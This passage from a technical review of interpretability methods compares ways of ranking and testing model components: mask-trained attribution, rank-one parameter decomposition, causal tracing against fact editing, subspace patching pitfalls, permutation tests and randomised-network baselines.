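Higher scores don't go with larger drops in accuracy either. Adversarial edits lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter base model by 18.8, 37.5 and 6.8 percentage points on the three tasks, and that of the smaller base model by only 0.1, 9.9 and 4.7. But the average score of every type of matrix was higher in the smaller model, and its embedding score on MNLI was 75 times as high. Gradients may not be comparable between models, but the mismatch also appears within the smaller model, which had its highest scores on MNLI but lost more accuracy on QQP.

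Nobody tested the ranked matrices by intervention. Asante and colleagues compressed whole models elsewhere in the study, which often made the models more robust. They could have tested the ranking directly by compressing only the down-projection matrices, and then only the attention output matrices, which ranked last in seven of the eight models.

### Learning which components to keep

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use the intervention to rank components. They look for an order such that, for any number $k$, keeping the top $k$ components and patching all the others from a donor preserves the behaviour as well as possible. The sets are nested like Russian dolls, so the top 10 components include the top 5.

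Each component gets a score $s_i$, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a budget $k$ at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from its own value and the donor's, in the proportions $\alpha_i$ and $1-\alpha_i$.
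4. Compute the loss, such as the negative logit difference, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The objective is the average loss over budgets:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_k\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\text{output with mask } \sigma(s + c_k)\big)\Big]$$

With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Raising the budget increases every value but never changes their order. Yan and colleagues' gradient search mixed activations in the same way but needed two penalties, one to keep the set small and one to keep the mask values near 0 or 1. Here the budget replaces both penalties, and one training run covers all set sizes.

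For evaluation, Arora and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the top $k$ components, patches the rest completely, and computes the same recovery score as for activation patching, which is 0 when every component is patched and 1 for the unaltered run. The main score is the area under the recovery curve as the share of components kept goes from 0.1% to 100%. Matryoshka attribution leads the public ranking with an average of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95.

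A set of components that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the kept components produced a logit difference several times that of the full model. The training objective rewards this, because the method can raise the logit difference by leaving out components that reduce it. Identifying those components is useful, but the resulting subset doesn't behave like the full model.

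Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score is unbounded and that large sets dominate it, so they add a second measure, compactness. This is the share of prompts on which the kept components still favour the right answer, averaged so that small sets count for more. Matryoshka attribution's lead is less consistent on compactness. Its closest competitor was integrated gradients, which average the gradient at points along the line between the two inputs. Matryoshka attribution beat them on some types of component and came close behind on others. It overtook them when it sampled small budgets more often, but this lowered its main score.

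Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of mask training, averaged over budgets, gives the same scores as a version of integrated gradients. Any advantage of mask training therefore comes from the later steps, where each component's gradient depends on which others the mask has already turned down. The rankings from mask training differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for MLP blocks and largely agreed for attention heads.

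The method also works on weights, if there are two versions of a model to compare. With $\theta_b$ and $\theta_s$ the weights of the two versions, the mask applies to the difference between them:

$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b)$$

The components are now rows or columns of weight matrices, scored by how much of a behavioural difference between the versions depends on them. In a test on refusals, a small share of the changed weights accounted for most of the difference. Unlike the gradient ranking, this method tests the weights causally, but it explains a difference between two models, and the "carefully" example involves only one.

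### Splitting matrices into parts

A matrix may be too coarse a unit for attribution. Bushnaq and colleagues split each matrix into a sum of rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each part reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$, so it contributes nothing when the input is perpendicular to $v_c$. In the two-by-two matrix above, the 2 and the 5 are two such parts, and only one of them contributes when the input is (1, 0).

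A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method trains the parts to have certain properties. They must add up to the original matrix, and as few as possible should be needed on any input. A second network predicts how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. Weakening or removing any combination of the unimportant parts should leave the model's output nearly the same. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the training procedure tries random ones and also uses gradient ascent to search for the one that changes the output most.

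The combinations matter because the effects of different parts can cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the logit difference and another subtracts 3. Removing just one shifts the logit difference by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its 24 matrices, excluding the embedding, split into about 10,000 parts that the model used at least occasionally. For an average token, the model needed 205 of them, or about nine per matrix. Attributing behaviour to a whole query matrix therefore lumps together a few parts that matter for the token and hundreds that don't.

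They then looked for the parts behind single predictions in two ways. In simple masking, the prediction only has to survive when the parts outside the selection are set to zero or weakened by a fixed amount. In adversarial masking, it must also survive the most damaging combination that the search can find.

| | "The princess lost", next word "her" | "< u , v", next symbol ">" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the full model | 0.586 | 0.547 |
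| Parts kept with simple masking | 6 | 14 |
| Parts kept with adversarial masking | 150 | 158 |

Of the six parts for "her", four carried the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two responded to the verb "lost". On their own, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the search chose which of the other parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are sufficient when everything else is switched off, but they leave out most of what keeps the prediction in place in the full model, such as parts that suppress competing words.

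The comparison between 6 and 150 isn't quite even, because the penalty on keeping parts was 11 times as strong with simple masking, which alone would shorten the list. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as strong, but the gap was almost as wide.

Another result for the bracket doesn't depend on these lengths. Removing the selected output parts of the layer 1 attention heads from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relied on them. Removing them from the list of 158 under simple masking left the probability at about 1. Under adversarial masking, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

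Adversarial masking can also count too many parts. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a strong enough search can exploit faint interference from parts that are barely involved in the computation. The result depends on how long the search runs, too. In a test of the whole decomposition, the divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. The figure of 150 is best read as evidence that six is far too few.

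If the parts are real units of computation, editing one should change the model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues took a part that was active on the first character of emoticons, kept its read direction and made it write towards the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small low-rank updates to the same matrix. An update trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects, while one trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They call the example cherry-picked, but it supports their account of what the part reads, because the edit took effect where they expected. It doesn't support an account of what the part originally wrote, because they chose the new output themselves.

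### Where a fact is and where one can change it

Many researchers check an attribution by editing the layer where a fact seems to be stored and seeing whether the fact changes. Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME together with causal tracing. ROME makes a rank-one change to the down-projection matrix of one MLP block, so that the model completes "Paris is located in" with, say, "Sweden". They used average tracing results to choose the layer.

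Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing predicts which edits work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact in nine different layers. Edit success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

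In layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. A regression on all the edits gave these results:

| Predictors of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so nearly all edits outside that layer worked. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% may mostly reflect that edits to the last layer work less well.

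Hase and colleagues' wider set of experiments is more convincing. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, on four further tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. On average, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance and left 41.5% unexplained, but adding the tracing effect never raised the total by more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when they edited the model to give the right answer on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

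One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that editing one layer can override a fact stored in another. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the logit for "France" and layer 12 adds nothing. Tracing should find layer 5, which is correct. An edit that makes layer 12 add 10 to the logit for "Sweden" will still change the answer, because the residual stream sums both contributions.

This defence of tracing seems sound, but it removes the usual reason for using edits to check tracing results. If an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, its success in the traced layer isn't evidence that the layer stores the fact.

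Tracing results can also depend on how the prompt is worded, a problem the reply doesn't address. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, a 2026 tool for exploring such edits, tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. If the traced layer depends on the prompt as much as on the fact, there is little reason to expect it to show where a permanent edit should go.

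Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers of 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and words with higher average tracing effects. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps predict edit success once the layer is known. Average tracing effects and average edit success can correlate across layers even if tracing individual facts doesn't improve the prediction.

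Using tracing to choose which layers to edit sometimes makes little practical difference. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with the traced layers and 94.8% with the last three. The gap was wider on a measure of finer-grained generalisation, at 75.0 against 70.9. Some researchers now choose layers in other ways, such as by gradients in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), while *Moir* (2026) still justifies its choice by tracing.

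### Optimised edits to chosen and random heads

Perhaps editing would be better evidence if editing the chosen location worked better than editing others. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers. They picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a fixed vector to each, pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, which made the model's answers more truthful.

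Wang and Veitch repeated this edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But they had used the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the edit. Where a probe is inaccurate, the vector is likely to be noisy too, and the edit may fail for that reason even if the head influences the behaviour.

They therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers:

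$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in \text{chosen}} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the attention heads of a layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and $W_h$ is head $h$'s output matrix. Training determines the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as an update to all the heads, but in many cases the random sets did too.

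Editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time matched the full update in five cases, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, editing any one of about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, so it makes little sense to say that truthfulness is located in a particular head.

The "single-head" edits depend on more than one head. The formula uses $b_h$ to restrict where an edit writes, but $a$ reads the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit could therefore use information about truthfulness from the other 31 heads and deliver it through the chosen one.

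An optimised edit can install a behaviour that the heads never had, so its success measures how well one can control the model from a location, not what the location does in the unedited model. The probe-chosen heads might therefore still matter in the unedited model, even when editing random heads works equally well. They did keep a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the model on the probabilities of fixed answers instead of on the answers it wrote. Ablating the chosen heads and comparing the damage with that from ablating random heads would test this more directly.

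### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can also succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this happens when a researcher patches one direction within an activation and leaves the rest alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

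$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Suppose $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, and the later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

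$$h_B' = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The difference in the disconnected coordinate has altered the dormant one, although the component does not help distinguish the prompts.

MLP blocks have many directions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 independent input directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to encode the order of the two names in IOI sentences, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Patching along either direction should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how far the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the preference reversed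 on average.

| Location | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the down-projection matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the direction's effect, even though that part can't affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, with the disconnected part defined by the query matrices of the heads that copy names, and patching the whole state gave a similar result. It is therefore a warning sign when patching one direction in a component has a large effect but patching the whole component has almost none.

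They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. In many layers, patching a learned direction in an MLP block made the model give another subject's answer, but patching the whole MLP activation almost never did.

These patches have a close connection to fact editing. In the MLP block, let $x$ be the activation that enters the down-projection matrix $W$ at the subject's last token, and suppose the patch adds $\lambda v$ to it. The block's output then changes by $\lambda W v$. A permanent edit can produce the same change:

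$$W' = W + \lambda (Wv)\,b^\top \quad\text{with } b\cdot x = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W'x = Wx + \lambda Wv$$

This is a rank-one edit of the kind ROME makes. Unlike the patch, it acts on every token whose activation isn't perpendicular to $b$, but Makelov and colleagues found that it changed the model's predictions in almost the same way.

A rank-one edit can therefore rewrite a fact in a layer that had no role in recalling it, which would explain why Hase and colleagues' edits worked in almost every layer. But the proof shows only that such edits exist. ROME's edits in GPT-J might instead have overridden the old answer through a pathway that the model uses.

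In the "carefully" example, suppose a rank-one edit to one down-projection matrix stops the answer from flipping. This repairs the model but doesn't show that the matrix helped cause the flip. To test that, a researcher could restore the original weights and patch the matrix's whole output from the "now" run into the "carefully" run. If the answer stays wrong, the edit probably works by adding something new.

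## Checking a ranking against chance and against controls

Any of the methods described so far can rank components, but some component will always come first. Before trusting the top-ranked components, a researcher needs to know what the same search would have found if no component mattered.

Suppose a researcher correlates the output of each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads with the change in the answer, and keeps the heads with a p-value below 0.05. If no head has any relation to the answer, each still has a 5% chance of passing, so she can expect about 7 heads (144 × 0.05) to pass by chance. If the heads are independent, at least one would pass in 99.9% of such searches. In a model with 1,024 heads, she can expect about 51 to pass.

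Heads aren't independent, because they read from the same residual stream. The expected number of false findings is still 7, but the actual number varies much more. One search may produce no false findings, and another may produce 30 because those heads all respond to the same accidental pattern in the prompts. A long list of significant heads could therefore still be due to chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/144, or 0.00035. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, regardless of how the heads are related. But it is too strict when many heads carry the same signal. If all 144 heads had identical outputs, she would in effect have run one test and would need no correction.

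The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. The researcher finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/144$, and keeps the $k$ heads with the smallest p-values. Under fairly mild assumptions, this limits the expected share of false findings among the selected heads to 5%. That is often good enough for a shortlist, where a false entry only wastes the computation needed to patch it, but a claim about one particular head needs stricter control.

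### The maximum-statistic permutation test

A permutation test can provide this control and still take account of how the heads are related. It uses shuffled data to find out how high the best of 144 scores tends to be by luck:

1. Compute a score for every head, such as the size of its correlation with the change in the answer over all questions.
2. Shuffle the answer changes among the questions. Using the same shuffle for every head breaks any link between heads and answers but keeps the relations among the heads.
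3. Recompute all 144 scores and write down only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example $B = 1{,}000$.
5. Give each head, with original score $s$, the corrected p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles whose highest score is at least } s\}}{B+1}$$

The added 1s count the original data as one of the possible arrangements. If all 144 heads were identical, the highest score in each shuffle would equal every head's score, and the correction would have no effect.

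With patching, each question gives a difference between the effect of patching a head and the effect of a control. If the head does no more than the control, positive and negative differences are equally likely, so the researcher can flip signs at random instead of shuffling. Here is an invented example with two heads and five questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
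| Head 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Head 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Only one of the 32 ways of setting the signs gives head 1 a total of 5, so its p-value when tested alone is 1/32, or about 0.03. But head 2 reaches 5 or more in seven other arrangements, such as the one that flips only the second question. The higher of the two totals is therefore at least 5 in 8 of the 32 arrangements, and head 1's corrected p-value is 0.25. Much of this increase is due to head 2 being noisier. Researchers usually divide each head's average by its standard error first, so that one noisy head doesn't set the threshold for all the others.

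The units have to match how the researcher collected the data. If her 500 prompts are ten versions each of 50 questions, she should treat each question as one unit, because versions of the same question tend to give similar results. She also has to take the maximum over everything she tried, which means 432 scores if she tried three output measures and reported the best.

Even a perfect permutation test only checks whether a correlation could be due to chance. In the earlier four-prompt example, component B had a correlation of 0.98 with the output, although B didn't affect the output. With enough prompts, B would easily pass the test because the correlation is real.

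### A search through Mistral-7B

Robbani (2026) applied this test to both observational and causal scores in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. The study examined whether Mistral-7B's activations reflect how demographic groups differ in their opinions, and whether the model's answers depend on this. It covered 169 groups of six types, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus. For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani computed one distance from their answers to Pew surveys and another from the model's activations on prompts that describe the groups. A component's *fidelity* is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances.

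The best of the 1,024 heads had a fidelity between 0.49 and 0.74, depending on the type of group. Robbani shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and recorded the best head's fidelity each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46. A fidelity of 0.4 would be respectable for a head chosen in advance, but it is roughly what the best of 1,024 heads can reach by chance. For all six types, the best head's fidelity on the real labels was above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels.

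The fidelity scores were still too high as estimates. When Robbani chose the head on half the groups and scored it on the other half, typical fidelity fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for age and party, and from 0.49 to 0.21 for race and religion, the weakest type. One head, number 16 in layer 11, had significant fidelity for every type.

Robbani also trained a linear probe on this head's 128 numbers to predict each group's answers. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. A simple baseline, which predicted the average of the other groups' answers to the same question, was closer still, so the probe's result doesn't show that the head holds detailed information about the groups. For the age and party groups, the average distance from the survey results was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for a probe and 0.133 for this baseline.

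The probe was therefore mostly predicting how people in general answer each question. When Robbani ranked the groups within each question, the correlation between the probe's ranking and the real one was between −0.05 and 0.07. Given the sampling noise in the surveys, even a perfect probe would have reached only about 0.8. The head's activations reflect average differences between groups over hundreds of questions, but they give little help in predicting which group will agree with a given statement.

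The model's answers hardly depended on the group either, since replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved them by less than 2% of their distance from the survey results. To locate this small effect, Robbani patched all 32 heads of one layer at a time, at the token that states the identity, with activations from another group. Robbani then measured how far the answers moved towards the other group's real answers, compared with a patch at a randomly chosen layer. Each type had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

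The last three columns of the table give p-values. The first two of these columns use the maximum-statistic test to correct for the search over 32 layers.

| Type of group | Fidelity | Best layer, treating 240 questions as independent | Best layer, treating 12 pairs as independent | Layer 11 only, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
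| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.015 | 0.27 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

Four of the six types pass when each question counts as a unit, but none passes when each pair does. The 20 questions for a pair share the same two identities, so they aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence.

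For race and ideology, the best layer was 11. Its p-value is 0.066 if it is treated as the best of 32 candidates and 0.0020 if it is treated as the only candidate. Robbani had chosen layer 11 from the fidelity scores before patching this type, so the smaller value is defensible. That value is also significant after a correction for 12 tests (two layers for each of six types), which lowers the threshold to 0.0042. But an earlier experiment on three of the other types involved 24 more tests. Counting all 36 would lower the threshold to 0.0014, and the result would narrowly miss significance.

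The random control layer may also carry the group's identity itself. If 8 of the 32 layers each moved the answers by 0.008 and the others did nothing, a random layer would move them by 0.002 on average. Subtracting that average would make every real effect look a quarter smaller. Robbani therefore repeated the tests against zero instead of the control layer, and no conclusion changed.

Robbani concludes that fidelity does not determine whether the model uses the information, since the clearest causal effect appeared in a type with low fidelity. This seems right, but the p-values make the contrast look larger than it is. At layer 11, patching produced 42% of the effect of a full identity swap for race and ideology, and 41% for age and party, the type with the highest fidelity. The two effects are about the same size, but the one for age and party is noisier. Six types in one model are also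 too few to estimate how fidelity and use are related.

For race and religion, patching only head 16 of layer 11 moved the answers away from the other group's real ones, and did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. To check whether any disturbance of this head would do the same, Robbani added a control that shuffled the order of the donor's 128 numbers, which keeps the vector's length but destroys its content. The shuffled donor changed the answers twice as much, but in no consistent direction, so the move away from the real answers depended on what the activation contained and not only on the size of the change.

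### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Shuffled labels are sometimes too easy a comparison, because even an untrained network's activations can be related to the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Like many analyses at the time, theirs did not correct for multiple comparisons, and it found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

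The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected). A probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

The correlations were weak, so a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives different words different vectors. Averaging the activations over a text therefore probably produces something like a scrambled word count. A probe can learn from this that "terrible" indicates a negative text, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

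The proposed test therefore compares the trained network with $B$ copies that have random weights. The researcher applies the same method to every network and scores each explanation in the same way, for example by the probe's accuracy. The p-value formula is the one above, with untrained networks in place of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 randomised models:

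| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Much better in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better in every layer | Only middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Much better | Better by the final layers |

The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech despite the second result, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparison with the untrained copies therefore measures how much the trained layers *add*. In the experiment on places, the randomised models kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to 38% by the end, and trained layers did somewhat better.

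Randomising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block has learned, and a partly trained checkpoint can show when in training the result appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which comparison they chose, since a method can pass one and fail another.

Untrained networks can also reveal artefacts of patching. For example, Liu and Chu's trend towards smaller differences after deeper overwrites should also appear in an untrained transformer. But an untrained model can't help us study why an answer flips from B to A, because it has no reliable answer.

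### When several causal accounts fit

Suppose a researcher has ruled out luck and shown by intervention that a component affects the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that her explanation may still be one of several that fit equally well. Its example has the same redundancy as the earlier model with two heads. Two components copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and either is enough to make the output 1:

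$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

A alone, B alone, and both together are all possible explanations of the output, since each reproduces it when everything else is switched off. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between A alone and B alone, because they are equally simple and A and B play the same role in the network. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either.

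Further interventions do help. The table compares the network with each account when the input is 0. A component outside an account is switched off, so setting it to 1 does not change the account's prediction.

| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Account with A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account with B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Account with both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

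Only the account with both components remains. In this example, those components make up the whole network, so the only correct account doesn't simplify it. In a large model, the researcher doesn't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate accounts. The paper recommends reporting all the accounts that fit, not just the one the method happened to return.

This ambiguity arises when a researcher says that head 3 is *where* the model does something. It doesn't apply to the effect of a particular intervention, such as whether restoring head 3 raises the logit difference by 1.2.

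### Comparing observational scores with causal effects

Observational scores would be much more useful if they reliably predicted the effects of interventions. Some do so fairly well when they closely match the intervention, such as the variance score that Li and colleagues used to choose which attention patterns to freeze. Scores did much worse in two other comparisons, but both comparisons have limitations that make the gap hard to interpret.

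In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on four question sets, once with a direct answer and once with written reasoning before the answer. They used sparse autoencoders to split the state at the answer position into features. Three observational scores measured how similar the active features were in the two runs, for example by the cosine similarity of their activations. The causal score was the fall in the answer's probability when the researchers removed the features active in both runs.

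They correlated the two kinds of score over examples within each layer, then averaged the correlations over layers. The 60 resulting averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.22, and 57 of them were between 0 and 0.2. An example with above-median cosine similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median causal effect, where 50% would mean no relation.

These correlations compare examples, so they show whether questions with more similar features also have larger effects, not whether a ranking of components predicts the components' effects. The study also covers only questions on which both runs gave the same answer.

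Some of the causal scores were close to their maximum, which left little variation for an observational score to predict. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the median fall in probability was 1.00 after rounding, so removing the shared features eliminated the answer almost completely in at least half the examples. But a weak positive correlation could partly be an artefact of the intervention, which removes more features when the two runs share more.

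Wang and colleagues checked the causal score against random features that were active only in the direct run. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, removing these random features lowered the answer's probability by 0.18, while removing the shared features lowered it by 0.94. However, there were often too few unshared features to form a fair control set of equal size. In Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, an average of 13.4 features were shared and only 4.2 were active in the direct run alone.

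On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B had about twice as many unshared features as shared ones, and the contrast was smaller. Removing random features lowered the probability by 0.10, and removing the same number of the most active features lowered it by 0.19. Across the study, choosing the most active features worked about as well as choosing the shared ones. Activation size, which can be computed without an intervention, was therefore a good indicator of which features mattered, although similarity between the runs did not reliably predict which examples would show large effects.

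The second comparison concerns Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells instead of text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention between genes matched a database of known regulatory links. The study used AUROC to measure how well attention predicts which genes change when experimenters suppress another gene. AUROC is the probability that a gene that changes gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The intact model scored 0.704 over 280 suppressed genes.

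| Heads removed | Fall in AUROC, top-ranked heads | Fall in AUROC, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Removing 20 random heads did more harm than removing the top 20, or even the top 50. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads did almost nothing, so the result seems to depend on which random heads are drawn. In an earlier version of the test, only one of three random draws caused a significant fall. The p-value for the 20 random heads is below $10^{-8}$, but it reflects variation between suppressed genes, not between sets of random heads.

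The choice of measure may explain the surprise. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13, so the outcome was probably computed from that layer's attention. If so, nothing after that attention step could affect the score, which would explain why it was unchanged by removing every head in layer 14 or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15. Attention matches the database best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, whereas roughly 70% of random heads would come before layer 13.

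Kendiukhov attributes the missing effects to redundancy. But in another check, altering the ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as altering the same number of random heads, so the ranked heads clearly affected something that didn't show up in the AUROC. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study also lacks a decisive positive control, a known causal link that the procedure ought to detect. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a head is unimportant or the test is insensitive. In the truthfulness edits, too, some random heads worked as well as the chosen ones. Surprising results for random heads are a reason to examine the intervention and the measure as well as the ranking.

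A simpler control in the same study is more convincing. How much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.88, far better than attention. Adding attention to a model that already used three simple gene properties of this kind lowered its AUROC by 0.0004. As with Robbani's baseline that ignored the group, a score that looked informative added nothing beyond a much simpler predictor.

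### Stability and specificity

A ranking can beat chance and still change with the sample, or look much the same for every task. A researcher can check both by counting how many components two rankings share. If each list contains $k$ of $n$ components chosen at random, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k^2}{n}$$

Two random lists of 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share 2.8 heads on average. Suppose a researcher studying how GPT-2 responds to the word "carefully" ranks the heads on two separate halves of her questions, and 14 of the top 20 are the same. The ranking is then fairly stable. She then ranks the heads for an unrelated task, such as choosing between singular and plural verbs, and 13 of the top 20 match those for "carefully". Most of her top heads seem to matter for many tasks, so they don't explain much about the response to "carefully".

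What counts as a large overlap depends on which layers the heads come from. If both lists come from the same four layers, which contain only 48 heads, the overlap expected by chance rises to 8.3. Two lists can therefore share many heads just because both consist mostly of heads in late layers. The shared heads may also do different things in the two tasks, so she should ablate the heads found for each task and measure the damage to both. Heads specific to "carefully" should have a larger effect on the flipped answers than on the verbs.

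Stability varied widely within Robbani's study. In 200 random splits of the groups, one head came first 87 times for religion and party, but no head came first more than 22 times for race and religion. These counts probably overstate the stability, because the random halves overlap across splits and can share accidental patterns. The head that came first 87 times, head 16 in layer 11, is the one with significant fidelity for all six types, so it is not specific to religion or party. Testing how well its activations reflect similarities between animals or cities could show whether it is specific to demographic groups at all.

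### Controls to report with an attribution

For a set of heads that supposedly carries the effect of "carefully", a researcher should report at least the following controls:

| Control | What she does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random components matched by layer and size | Patches many random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and similar changes in activation | An effect that most patches of this kind would have |
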